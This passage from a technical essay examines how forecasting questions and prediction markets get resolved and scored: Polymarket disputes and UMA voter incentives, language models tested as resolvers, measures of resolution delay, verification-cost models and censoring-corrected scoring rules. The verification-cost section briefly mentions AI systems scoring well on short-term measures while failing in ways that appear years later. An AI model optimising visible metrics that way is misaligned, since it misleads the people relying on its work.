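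An error rate of 0.9% looks inconsistent with a dispute rate of 0.2%, since errors normally come to light only through disputes. The likely explanation is that Polymarket has grown so fast that most proposals in Jia and colleagues' data date from after the whitelist. Kota's dispute rate of about 1.5% may also describe the earlier period.

According to Polymarket's documentation, an undisputed outcome resolves about two hours after it is proposed, and a disputed one takes four to six days in total. These times describe the procedure, and the truth may have been public long before the market resolved. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) therefore dates each event by the first web report that satisfies the market's rule. Estimates of resolution delays from market data should use the same method, because otherwise time spent voting could be mistaken for time the event took to happen.

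Trading usually continues during a dispute, when traders are betting on how the vote will go. Jia and colleagues found trades within 24 hours in 2,347 of the disputed markets.

### Three disputes and their causes

Polymarket offered the contract "MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by May 31, 2026?" The company, now called Strategy, sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May and reported the sale to the US securities regulator on 1 June. Two people proposed "No" in turn, others disputed both proposals, and the question went to a vote. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test*, voters could choose "No" if the announcement date counted, "Yes" if the sale date did, or "Too Early".

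Strategy sold bitcoin before the market's deadline, but Polymarket had added a note that confirmation after the deadline did not count. During the vote, "Yes" traded below one cent, so traders considered "No" almost certain. Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* points out that the market's rules referred to when the sale occurred. Polymarket's documentation says that a clarification cannot change the fundamental intent of a question, and on any ordinary reading this one did. A separate, later date for the verdict would have avoided the dispute, which involved over $60 million of trading.

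Polymarket asked whether President Zelensky would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025, and he attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Several news outlets called it a suit, but some traders objected that it was not a matching set or had no tie. People proposed and disputed both answers, and UMA's vote settled on "No". According to Wen and colleagues, this market had more than $200 million in trading volume, about a fifth of the total for all disputed events in their data. Both sides could look at the same photographs but disagreed about what counts as a suit, so more evidence would hardly have helped.

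The third dispute shows why it matters who votes. In April 2026 traders bet on whether Israel and Hezbollah would reach a ceasefire. Israel then agreed a truce with the Lebanese government, and traders disagreed about whether it covered Hezbollah. Voters holding 87% of the tokens cast decided that it did. Some losing traders alleged manipulation, but a spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA said it had never seen credible evidence of any.

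The Journal could not show that voters with money on the outcome had decided this case, but it found at least one such voter in more than 300 disputes over the previous year, nearly one in five. In most disputes the ten largest wallets held more than half of the votes. One committee member at a voting pool acknowledged that he routinely bet on markets while taking part in votes on them. He argued that voters with no stake spend five minutes at most on their research.

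A stake in the outcome may make people read more carefully, but it also gives them a reason to prefer one answer. The penalty for voting with the minority doesn't fix this, because it encourages voters to predict how the majority will vote. If a few large holders have a stake in "Yes", a small holder who believes the answer is "No" may still do better by voting "Yes".

### The letter of the rules or the intent of the question

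A judge can apply the rules as written or decide based on what the question was meant to find out. The forum post *Systematizing Epistemics* compares this choice to the one between accounting standards, where American standards rely on detailed rules and international ones rely more on general principles.

The best argument for resolving a market by the letter of its rules is that strangers can agree on the wording in advance. Someone who buys a contract at 40 cents needs to know what will make it pay out, and can't be sure what the question's writer intended. Clear rules also leave less room for a biased judge, and a program can apply them. One commenter on the post became less comfortable using Polymarket after it, in their view, changed the criteria for a US election market.

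Intent matters more to the people who read the forecasts. The post's example is a question meant to forecast COVID-19 cases that ends up forecasting how quickly a country rolls out tests. Rules can also rely on a bad source. One Polymarket market, on whether the US Department of Government Efficiency would cut $3 billion of diversity contracts, relied on a tracking website. Protos reports that the site showed more than $3 billion but that the figures behind it were false, so following the rules literally would have meant paying out on false figures.

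When traders are unsure how a judge will interpret the outcome, a contract's price is no longer a forecast of the event itself. Suppose they think the event has a 60% chance of happening, and that the judge would rule "Yes" 80% of the time if it happened and 5% of the time if it didn't. The contract is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 50 cents, ten points below the traders' estimate of the event's probability.

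The post's author suggests in the comments that intent should decide between readings when the wording is ambiguous but shouldn't override clear wording. A commenter replied that people disagree about which wordings are clear, and this has happened in prediction markets. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement satisfied a requirement of "permanent" peace, a word that seems clear until someone has to apply it to an actual agreement.

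Whether judges should follow a question's text or its intent depends on who they are. Anonymous voters with bets of their own should probably stay close to the text, because appeals to intent give them room to favour their own side. A research team that wants to learn about the world, and whose judge has no stake, can safely follow intent if it writes the intent down before anyone forecasts.

### Language models as judges

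A language model has no bets and can decide a case in minutes, so several groups have tested models as judges. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), an automated system decided 1,499 questions, and an expert forecaster rechecked a random 100 of them. Kota gave three models the same search results for 1,189 markets that Kalshi had already decided. Wen and colleagues let five models search the web on 259 disputed Polymarket markets and told them to use only information from before the verdict.

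| Test | Cases | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* | 100 forecasting questions | An expert's verdict | 96% |
| Kota | 1,189 Kalshi markets | Kalshi's verdict | 82% for the best single model, 83% for a weighted vote of all three |
| Wen and colleagues | 259 disputed markets | UMA's verdict | 71% to 90%, depending on the model |

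The 96% has a 95% interval of roughly 90% to 98%, after the study's adjustment for the small sample. Wen and colleagues' figures measure agreement with UMA, so a model that disagreed may have been right. The figures may also be too high, because a model told to ignore later information could still find the verdict online.

Accuracy depends heavily on the type of question. In Kota's test, it was above 92% for sports and financial markets but below 67% for markets on cryptocurrencies and companies. Kota also cites a test by Chainlink's research arm in which a model was right on 99.7% of sports questions but only 84–85% of those on politics and cryptocurrencies. Stronger models than Kota's were already available in 2026, so the best current error rates are probably lower.

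Models seem particularly bad at recognising when a question has no proper answer. The expert thought 3 of the 100 questions should have been annulled, but the system had annulled only one of them. If 3% is typical, the system should have annulled about 45 of the 1,499 questions, but it annulled five. Contradictory evidence is also a problem. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) reports over 95% accuracy for an earlier web-searching resolver, and half of the discrepancies came from conflicting information online that left even the researchers unsure.

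Asking the same model again does little to catch these errors. Qwen Max, one of the models Wen and colleagues tested, disagreed with UMA on 28 of the 259 markets, but its answer varied across three runs on only 10, so it must have repeated the disagreement every time on at least 18. Using different models helps only slightly, because they tend to make the same mistakes. When Kota had the three models debate, accuracy fell to about 76%, because models with correct answers switched to the answers of models that were confidently wrong.

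Agreement between models is more useful for deciding which cases need a person. Kota's three models independently gave the same answer with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.9% of those. Since the weighted vote was right on 83% of all questions, it must have been right on only about 71% of the rest. Sending the rest to human judges would leave them more than half of the questions.

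## Comparing tasks by delay and resolved fraction

Sending an unclear case to human judges may improve the verdict but delay it. Someone choosing between tasks faces a similar trade-off when one task resolves slowly but nearly always and another resolves quickly but less often. Suppose that 90% of the cases in task A resolve, each two years after the answer, and 40% of the cases in task B resolve, each after a week, while the rest never resolve.

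### Two measures

If an answer is useful only until a certain date, the number to compare is F(H), the share of cases that resolve within the horizon H. A team that must choose between two AI systems within a year has H = 1. By then, none of task A's cases have resolved, while 40% of task B's have. If the team had three years to decide, 90% of A's cases would resolve in time, but still only 40% of B's.

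F(H) gives full credit to a result that arrives the day before the deadline and none to one that arrives the day after. If results lose value gradually, a better measure is the *discounted share*:

V = ∫ e^(−rt) dF(t)

A case that resolves after t years counts as e^(−rt) of a case, where r is the rate at which results lose value. At r = 0.1, a result loses about 10% of its value each year, and task A scores 0.9 × e^(−0.2) = 0.74.

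| Rate r per year | A result loses half its value in | V for task A | V for task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 years | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| 0.41 | 1.7 years | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 8 months | 0.12 | 0.39 |

The two tasks tie when 0.9e^(−2r) = 0.4e^(−r/52), which gives r = 0.41. One way to choose r is to estimate the chance that the answer will stop mattering in the next year. The rate should be high for testing an AI model that its maker will soon replace and low for comparing treatments for a common disease.

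### When one number is enough

Integrating by parts gives V = r ∫ e^(−rt) F(t) dt, so V is also the expected value of F(H) if the deadline H is unknown and arrives at a constant rate of r per year. At r = 0.41, the average deadline is 2.4 years away.

If one task's resolution curve is never below another's, that task is at least as good for every H and every r, and any of these numbers will rank the two correctly. If the curves cross, as those of A and B do at two years, the ranking depends on the user's H or r, so a single number is enough only for a single user who knows theirs. A comparison for many readers, such as a list of benchmarks for several laboratories, should show the whole curves, or at least F at several horizons.

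Unfinished records are another reason to show the curve. In the three-cohort example from the section on estimation, F(3) is 55%, but V also depends on what happens to the open cases. It is lowest if none of them ever resolves and highest if they all resolve the next day. If we place each year's resolutions in the middle of the year, V lies between 0.49 and 0.83 at r = 0.1, and between 0.34 and 0.44 at r = 0.5. The range is narrower at the higher r, so users who discount delay more heavily can rely on shorter records.

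### How often the verdict is right

Both measures count a wrong verdict as a resolution. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework for handing tasks to AI agents, points out that errors may surface only long after a task is marked complete. A comparison therefore needs a third number, c, the share of verdicts that are right.

Suppose c is 95% for task A and 80% for task B, perhaps because a check that takes a week has less evidence to go on. Multiplying by c gives the share of cases that resolve correctly, 0.86 for A and 0.32 for B. But this treats a wrong verdict as no worse than an open case, even though somebody may act on it. If a wrong verdict does as much harm as a right one does good, the multiplier should be c − (1 − c), or 2c − 1. The multiplier is then 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B, and zero for a check that is no more accurate than a coin toss.

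| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| V at r = 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| V at r = 0.1, times 2c − 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| V at r = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| V at r = 0.5, times 2c − 1 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

Task A is now ahead at r = 0.5, and the two tasks tie at r = 0.61 instead of r = 0.41. If a wrong verdict did four times as much harm as a right one does good, task B would be worth nothing, however fast it was.

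Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, derive a similar multiplier for a checker that picks the best of several answers. They assume that the checker's score and the true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. True quality is then ρ times the score plus noise that is independent of it. Picking the highest score doesn't change the average noise, so the checker delivers ρ times the gain of a perfect one. For yes-or-no verdicts, the correlation is exactly 2c − 1 if half the true answers are yes and both kinds of error are equally common.

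The rule didn't predict the results of the paper's own experiments well. A checker with a correlation of about 0.50 delivered only 0.32 of a perfect checker's value when choosing among 4,096 computer programs. AI judges with a correlation of about 0.12 delivered 0.74 of a perfect checker's value when choosing among 32 answers, because they were good at recognising the best answers despite the low overall correlation.

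The checker's picks also got worse, relative to a perfect checker's, as the number of candidates grew. In the smallest experiment, they were worth 64% as much with 16 candidates and 13% as much with 2,048. These are small proof-of-concept tests, but they suggest that c is lower for answers selected because they passed the check. The best way to measure c is to take a random sample of verdicts from the cases where people will use them and recheck it with a stronger method. Counting only overturned verdicts as errors would make c look too high, because some errors are never discovered.

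### Delay as a cost

Catalini, Hui and Wu, in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat delay as part of the cost of checking:

cost to verify = w · t / S

Here t is the feedback latency, the time until the outcome becomes known, w is the wage of the expert who checks the answer, and S is the expert's experience. A longer delay raises the cost even when checking takes an hour, because the expert remains responsible until the outcome is known. Experience lowers the cost because an experienced expert can often predict the outcome.

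A task is verifiable in this model if checking an answer costs less than a budget, which depends on what the task is worth and who pays for mistakes. Suppose w is $1,000 a month, S is 2 and the budget is $6,000. The longest affordable delay is then 6,000 × 2 / 1,000 = 12 months. Checking an answer costs $12,000 in task A, which is over the budget, and about $115 in task B, which is within it.

The model then asks whether an AI system can do the task more cheaply than a person.

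| | Checking is affordable | Checking is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a person | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| A person is cheaper than AI | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

In the Runaway Risk Zone, companies have a reason to use AI whether or not anyone can check the work. Catalini and colleagues consider most tasks whose outcomes take several years to become known, including corporate strategy and venture capital, too expensive to check. An AI system can do well at these tasks on short-term measures, such as quarterly results, while failing in ways that show up years later.

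More computing power moves tasks into the top row, but it doesn't make people better at checking them. Experts gain experience partly by doing routine work, and in the model they do less of it as AI takes over. If S fell by half in the example, the longest affordable delay would fall from 12 months to 6. Hiring more experienced experts may not help either, because wages may rise faster than experience.

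Catalini and colleagues suggest raising the budget by making companies liable for failures, raising S by giving people simulated practice, and shortening t through better monitoring. Monitoring would help where the delay comes from effort, as with the old kernel bugs, but much less where it comes from waiting. AI checkers would be cheaper than experts, but Catalini and colleagues warn that they may share the blind spots of the systems they check. If they do, c would fall along with the cost of checking, and only the drop in cost would be easy to see.

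The model gives each task a single latency, t, and leaves out the resolved fraction, π. If t is the week that Task B's resolved cases take, a small budget seems to be enough. If t is the average over all cases, it is infinite, because 60% of them never resolve, and no budget is large enough. Neither value describes a task in which 40% of cases resolve quickly. The formula also assumes that somebody relies on the answer during the wait. Leaving a forecast about 2050 open does almost no harm if nobody acts on it.

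### Company promises that stay open

*Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* measures how checkable companies' promises are and how they turned out. Annotators labelled 1,000 claims from 50 filings, dated 2011 to 2025, that companies made when they first sold shares to the public. They judged 28.2% of the claims directly verifiable, such as a promise to launch a product in a named country by a named quarter. Another 57.1% were indirectly verifiable, such as a plan to expand abroad, and 14.7% were aspirational, with no clear test. They then looked in later filings for evidence of the outcomes.

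| Outcome | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Delivered | 36.9% |
| Partially delivered | 29.6% |
| Not delivered | 3.1% |
| Reversed | 0.7% |
| Indeterminate | 29.7% |

Even if all 147 aspirational claims were labeled indeterminate, at least 150 verifiable claims must have been too, so at least 18% of the verifiable claims have no verdict. Some may get one later, because the indeterminate label also covers claims whose period hasn't ended.

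The finding that 3.8% of the claims ended in failure or reversal is weak evidence that companies keep their promises. The annotators recorded a failure only when they found evidence of one, and they searched filings that the companies wrote themselves. Companies at least partly delivered on between 66.5% and 96.2% of the claims, depending on how the indeterminate ones turned out. The researchers also chose filings that contained a letter from the chief executive or founder, so the figures don't describe companies in general.

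Eight language models judged the same claims from a shared set of retrieved passages. They agreed with the annotators on 18.1% to 44.1% of the claims, counting missing answers as errors. Answering "delivered" every time would have matched 36.9%. One model labelled 37.5% of the claims as delivered, close to the annotators' 36.9%, but agreed with them on only 35.1% of all the claims. A similar total is therefore poor evidence that a model's individual verdicts are right.

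The resolved fraction also depended on the judge. The annotators reached a definite verdict on 70.3% of the claims, and the models on between 36.5% and 64.7%. Two teams could therefore publish different resolution curves for the same claims if one used a more cautious judge.

### Software, research, drugs and forecasts

Comparing published figures across fields is risky because they often have different denominators. Slashdot's *How Long Does It Take to Fix Linux Kernel Bugs?* repeats a figure from Qu's data, that 86.5% of kernel bugs are found within five years. That figure is G(5), which counts only the bugs that are eventually found. If half of all kernel bugs never surface, F(5) is 43%.

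Ranking tasks may be impossible even within one field if π is unknown. If delays are exponential with mean m, the discounted share is V = π/(1 + rm). Alexopoulos and colleagues found mean vulnerability lifetimes of 2.1 years for Chromium and 7.1 for OpenSSL, which give V = 0.83π and 0.58π at r = 0.1. Despite its longer delay, OpenSSL would have the higher V if people eventually found 90% of its vulnerabilities and only 60% of Chromium's, but nobody knows either share.

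In the table below, "at least" marks a lower bound on π for the cases in that record, taken from the share already resolved.

| Task | Delay among resolved cases | Eventual resolved fraction, π | How often the verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel bugs (Qu) | Median 0.7 years | Unknown | Unknown |
| Vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects (Alexopoulos and colleagues) | Median 3.0 years | Unknown | Unknown |
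| Research claims (SCORE) | 7 to 17 years from paper to published replication | At least 4% | Unknown; the replication rate runs from 29% to 75%, depending on the criterion |
| Cancer drugs: the FDA's final decision (Tibau and colleagues) | Median 3.1 years to conversion, 3.8 to withdrawal | At least 80% | Unknown; some conversions lack evidence that patients live longer or better |
| Cancer drugs: whether they extend life (Naci and colleagues) | Unknown | At least 63% | Unknown |
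| Forecasts about AI progress (Metaculus) | Mostly set by the deadline, from six months to over six years | At least 62% | Unknown here; on other questions, an expert agreed with 96 of 100 automated verdicts |
| Forecasts about threats to humanity (Forecasting Research Institute) | Up to three years so far; some questions run to 2100 | At least 22% | Unknown |
| Company promises (*Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?*) | Unknown | At least 70% | Unknown; language models matched people on 18% to 44% |

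## Scoring predictions that resolve late, partly or ambiguously

A forecast can receive part of its score while its question is still open. If someone gives an event a 40% chance of happening within two years and it doesn't, a forecast of 10% already looks better than one of 40%, even though the event may still happen later.

### Partial credit over time

Suppose a forecaster puts a probability of 0.2 on an event happening in year one, 0.2 on year two, 0.1 on year three, and 0.5 on later or never. If the event hasn't happened after two years, the forecaster gave a total probability of 0.6 to the outcomes that are still possible, so the log score so far is ln 0.6 = −0.51.

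That score is a sum with one term per year. Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast implied for that year's result, given that the event had not already happened. If the event doesn't happen in the first year, that year's term is ln 0.8 = −0.22. If it doesn't happen in the second year either, the second term is ln(0.6/0.8) = −0.29.

| What happens | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
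|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens in year two | −0.22 | −1.39 | – | ln 0.2 = −1.61 |
| The event happens in year three | −0.22 | −0.29 | −1.79 | ln 0.1 = −2.30 |
| Nothing happens in three years | −0.22 | −0.29 | −0.18 | ln 0.5 = −0.69 |

No term is positive, so the score so far is an upper limit on the final one, but it is a poor guide to who will win. A rival who gave a probability of 0.05 to each of the three years would be ahead after two years without the event, with ln 0.9 = −0.11. If the event then happened in year three, the rival would finish on ln 0.05 = −3.00 and lose.

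The *censored log score* is the logarithm of the probability given to the time of the event or, if observation ended first, of the probability that the event would take longer than that. Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, proved that it is proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. The proof starts with observation that ends at a fixed time. If it always ends after two years, for example, there are only three possible results (year one, year two or neither), and the score is an ordinary log score on those three. If the end varies from case to case for reasons unrelated to when the event happens, the expected score is an average of such scores, and honest forecasts give the best expected value for each of them.

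As with the Kaplan–Meier estimate, the end of observation must be unrelated to when the event happens, but here this has to hold only among cases with the same recorded features. Suppose half of a group of start-ups will fail within a year, but 40% of the failing ones stop reporting first and so are left out of the year's score. Of every 100 start-ups, the record then shows 30 failures and 50 survivors. The forecast with the best expected score is 30/80, or 37.5%, although the true failure rate is 50%.

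Even when the condition holds, the score tests only the part of the forecast that covers the observed period. If two years pass without the event, the score is the same whether the forecaster put all of the remaining 0.6 probability on year three or none of it. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* that a five-year probability has to rely on extrapolation if observation lasts two years, whatever the scoring rule.

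Observation can also end partway through a time step. If it ends halfway through year three, a forecast in whole years gives no probability for the half year. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (Yanagisawa, 2023) describes a simple version of the score that treats the whole step as over. Here that gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, while spreading year three's 0.1 evenly over the year would give ln 0.55 = −0.60. The difference is small when the steps are short, and Yanagisawa's experiments suggest using more than 16 steps.

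### The censoring-weighted Brier score

Many forecasts give only one probability, such as a 40% chance that something happens within two years. Dropping every case whose observation ended too soon to show the outcome favours forecasts that are too high. Suppose 100 events each have a 40% chance of happening within two years, split evenly between the first year and the second, and people watch 50 of them for two years and 50 for only one. On average, 20 of the first 50 happen and 30 don't. Of the other 50, 10 happen in the first year and 40 are dropped because their outcome is unknown. The event therefore happened in 30 of the 60 cases that remain, so a forecast of 50% would score better than the correct forecast of 40%.

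| Result | Cases | Weight | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happened in the first year | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Happened in the second year | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Had not happened after two years | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Had not happened after one year, when observation ended | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Dropping the 40 unknown cases leaves 30 events in 60 cases, so a forecast of 50% would score better than the correct 40%. The *censoring-weighted Brier score*, which Erika Graf and colleagues proposed in 1999, corrects this with weights like those for resolved answers in the section on missing outcomes. Let C(t) be the probability that people are still watching a case at time t, p the forecast and H the horizon. A case in which the event happened at time t, before H, scores (1 − p)²/C(t). A case still without the event at H scores p²/C(H), and a case whose observation ended before H without the event scores 0. The average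 is over all n cases, including those that score 0.

In the example, C is 1 in the first year and 0.5 in the second. The weighted cases add up to 40 events in 100. The correct forecast of 40% scores 0.24, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

The weights work only if C is the same for every kind of case, or if the scorer knows how it differs. Suppose the 50 questions with two years of observation opened in 2024, the other 50 opened in 2025, and forecasters can see the opening dates. For the 2025 questions, the 10 events from the first year count and non-events never do, so the best forecast is 100%. For the 2024 questions, the weighted record has 30 events and 60 non-events, so the best forecast is 33%. Someone who gave these false forecasts would score 0.20, which beats the 0.24 for honest forecasts.

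Rindt and colleagues built a similar case in a simulation. A false forecast got a better (lower) weighted Brier score than the true one, 0.204 against 0.220. The censored log score ranked the two correctly.

The problem can also occur with real data. *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (Kvamme and Borgan, 2019) compares forecasts of how long customers would keep their subscriptions to KKBox, a music-streaming service. Observation ended for everyone on 29 January 2017, so recent customers had the shortest records. One method used the open cases correctly, while another dropped each customer once observation ended, which makes cancellations look too common. The second method scored better at long horizons. Estimating C from each customer's characteristics mostly reversed that result, but not at the longest horizons.

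Better estimates of C can't solve this if the opening date reveals when observation will end. For the 2025 questions, the true C is then zero after two years, so reweighting lacks the overlap it needs. If C is close to zero but still positive, one case can dominate the score. Kvamme and Borgan suggest capping the weights, for example at 100, which makes the score steadier but adds some bias.

Their own solution is simpler. It scores each horizon using only the cases that were planned to be observed for that long, whether or not the event came early. In the example, that leaves the 50 questions from 2024, with 20 events and 30 non-events, and the best forecast is again 40%. This is close to Paleka and colleagues' rule for questions with deadlines. The method discards half of the cases here, and it requires knowing the planned end of observation for every case, so it doesn't work if observation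 can end without warning.

Yanagisawa keeps the open cases and splits each one into part yes and part no. An event that had not happened after one year has a 0.2/0.8 = 25% chance of happening in the second, so it counts as a quarter of a yes and three quarters of a no. The score is proper if that 25% is right, but the split depends on the true probabilities, which nobody knows. Taking the split from the forecast being scored is wrong because a bad forecast can then beat the correct one. A forecaster who expected nothing to happen in the second year would give a two-year probability of 20%, and all 40 open cases would count as full noes. That forecast would score 0.22, which is better than the correct forecast's 0.24.

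In simulations by Jonkers and colleagues, scores that took the split from each forecast sometimes ranked the true forecast below false ones. In one setting, the researchers designed four false forecasts to exploit this flaw, and two versions of the Brier score ranked the true forecast last of five. The researchers' own scores, which use the same estimate of C for every forecast, ranked the true forecast first in all four settings.

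*When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues, 2022) argues that the censored log score and the weighted Brier score can both fail when some cases never resolve. However, its calculation leaves out cases that have neither an event nor an end of observation. A record that closes on a stated date avoids this problem because every open case then has an end of observation. The problem does arise if somebody deletes the open cases. If 60 of 100 cases are open at the horizon and the record omits 25 of them, the best forecast of the open share falls from 60% to 35/75, or 47%.

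### What unequal weights do to an honest forecast

Most of these failures happen because yes outcomes and no outcomes count by different amounts. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of yes is p and reports q, and that a yes counts with weight a and a no with weight b. The expected log score is

a · p · ln q + b · (1 − p) · ln(1 − q)

The best q is where a small change no longer helps, which means that ap/q = b(1 − p)/(1 − q). Solving for q gives

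q = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The Brier score gives the same answer. If a and b are equal, q = p and honesty is best. Otherwise, the odds of yes in the best report are the honest odds multiplied by a/b.

Suppose a tournament halves the weight of results that arrive late. When a question asks whether something will happen by a deadline, a no can't be confirmed until the deadline, so it always arrives late. If every yes arrives in time for full weight, then a yes has weight a = 1 and a no has weight b = 0.5. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.5 does best by reporting 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 0.67. The tournament could avoid this by setting the weight from the deadline before anyone forecasts, so that a question with a distant deadline gets half weight whichever way it resolves.

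Annulment has the same effect if yes and no questions are annulled at different rates. Suppose that of 100 questions, 60 would resolve yes and 40 no, and that the organisers annul half of the yes cases and a quarter of the no cases, perhaps because the event tends to destroy the evidence. Then a = 0.5 and b = 0.75, which leaves 30 yes and 30 no questions. The best report is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.5, although the true probability is 0.6. If the organisers knew the two rates, they could convert the 0.5 back to 0.6, but they could estimate the rates only by finding out how some of the annulled questions turned out.

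Annulment rewards forecasters for stating the probability of yes given that the question is not annulled. Someone who asks "if it rains today, will it rain tomorrow?" wants to know that probability, so the question should be annulled if today is dry.

### Outcomes that are partly yes

Sometimes an event partly happens, or the evidence favors one outcome without settling the question. *types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured animal products for less than $100 by the end of 2021. As the date approached, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as selling something regularly, and the two sides used an arbiter.

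A judge could also record a fraction, such as 0.7 yes. The Brier score for a forecast p is then (p − 0.7)² and the log score is 0.7 ln p + 0.3 ln(1 − p), and both are best when p is 0.7. So before the outcome is known, the best forecast is the average fraction the forecaster expects. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance of a clear yes, a 40% chance of a clear no and a 30% chance of an ambiguous outcome that the judge would record as 0.7. The best forecast is 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 51%. If the judge would annul the question when the outcome is ambiguous, the best forecast is 0.3/0.7 = 43%.

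When a question resolves to a fraction such as 0.7, readers need to know what the fraction means. If it is the judge's probability that the event happened, and such judgements are right on average, forecasters still do best by reporting the probability of the event. If it means that 70% of a promise was kept, forecasts combine how much will happen with how likely it is, so a forecast of 70% could mean a 70% chance of complete success or certainty that 70% of the promise will be kept.

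Fractional outcomes can also make a question look too easy. If a question resolves to 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 gets a perfect Brier score of 0. Averaging the scores for yes and no, as 0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p² for a forecast p, gives it 0.21 instead. Averaging adds 0.21 to every forecast's score on this question, so the best forecast is still 0.7, but the averaged score is fairer for comparing people who answered different questions.

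Resolving a question to a fraction is better than annulling it when evidence for one outcome is more likely to disappear. In the example with 40 annulled questions, 30 would have resolved yes. If a judge gave each of the 40 a fraction of 0.75, the average outcome would return to 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.6, and forecasters could again report their real beliefs. This works only if the judge can tell that most of the missing cases were yes.

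Annulling a question is better than recording a fraction when the judge knows nothing about the outcome. Suppose 20% of questions became impossible to judge at random and the judge recorded each of those as 0.5. Someone who believed 90% would do best by reporting 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%. If the judge annulled those questions instead, the best report would stay at 90%. Annulment is also better when the question's premise has failed, or when the judge has a stake in the outcome and might bias the fraction. When Kalshi pays out at the last traded price, traders with a stake in the outcome have set the fraction.

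### Metaculus and Manifold

Metaculus scores every forecast for as long as it stands. Its *Baseline score* rescales the log score so that a forecast of 50% gets 0 and a perfect forecast gets 100. A forecast of 80% earns 68 points if the answer is yes and loses 132 if it is no. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a question is open for five days and resolves yes. A forecaster who makes no forecast on the first day, then forecasts 40%, 70%, 70% and 80% on the next four, gets 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68, an average of 27.

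If a question resolves early, Metaculus scores the remaining time until the scheduled close as zero. Someone who said 80% throughout a two-year question that resolves yes after one year therefore gets 34 points instead of 68. Averaging only over the time the question was open would give them the full 68, but it would also give extra weight to questions that resolve yes early.

The formula for unequal weights gives the size of the effect. Suppose a two-year question has a 20% chance of resolving yes at the end of the first year, a 20% chance of resolving yes at the end of the second, and a 60% chance of resolving no. Without the zeros, the first-year forecast gets full weight if the question ends early and half weight otherwise. The best first-year forecast is then (0.2 + 0.1)/(0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3) = 50%, although the true probability is 40%. With the zeros, the first year always gets half the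 weight, and 40% is best. Metaculus also has a "spot" version of its scores, which counts only the forecast standing at one chosen moment.

Metaculus resolves a question as "ambiguous" when nobody can tell what happened, and annuls it when a key assumption failed. It scores neither kind. Leaving questions unscored is safest when the reason for doing so has nothing to do with the answer. Under its competition rules, last changed in June 2025, staff can resolve a question again after announcing the winners, but they normally will not change the prizes.

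On Manifold, people trade with play money, and the person who writes a question usually decides its outcome. They can resolve it as yes, no, a percentage or N/A. Resolving it as N/A cancels the trades. *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a guide to the site, recommends a percentage such as 75% for many ambiguous outcomes. It recommends N/A only for questions that aren't really predictions, such as "Is Trump good?", and for questions whose rules specify N/A in advance.

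A trader's profit doesn't depend on how long a question was open. Someone who buys a yes share at 20 cents gains 80 cents if the answer is yes, whether that takes a month or five years. This avoids Metaculus' problem with averages, but it makes slow questions unattractive. Young notes in *Scoring Rules* that any rule based on profit has this drawback.

The effect on prices can be large where people trade with real money. Suppose a yes would pay out after five years and a no after ten, and traders could earn 5% a year elsewhere. Someone who thinks yes has a 50% chance would pay up to 39 cents for a yes share and up to 30 cents for a no share. If everyone agreed on 50%, nobody would trade at a yes price between 39 and 70 cents, so a badly wrong price could last for years.

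Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discusses two partial remedies for late resolution. Traders can sell before the outcome, so someone who was right early may profit as others come to agree, but that profit depends on other people's opinions rather than on the truth. A market could also invest the stakes in a fund that tracks the stock market. Over 100 years at 5% a year, the fund alone would return about 131 times the stake, and correcting a price that was 5% wrong would raise that to only about 138 times.

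Even under a proper rule, a person's average over resolved questions may reflect their choice of questions as well as their skill. Under the points system that Metaculus used in 2021, some forecasts earned points even if they were completely wrong. Astral Codex Ten reports the complaint that random guesses on a thousand questions could therefore earn more than an hour of careful work on one. Metaculus has since moved to *Peer scores*, which compare each forecaster's log score with everyone else's and add up to zero on every question. In tournaments, a skipped question counts as zero. Good Judgment Open compares people with the community's average Brier score, which according to Young encourages them to answer only when they think they know more than the others.

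### Choosing a rule

| Situation | Rule | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The event could happen at any time, and the record may end first | Censored log score, with a term for each period | Observation may end because the event is near, and the score can't test anything beyond the record |
| One probability for a fixed horizon, with a planned end of observation for every case | Brier score on the cases whose plan reaches the horizon | Few cases at long horizons |
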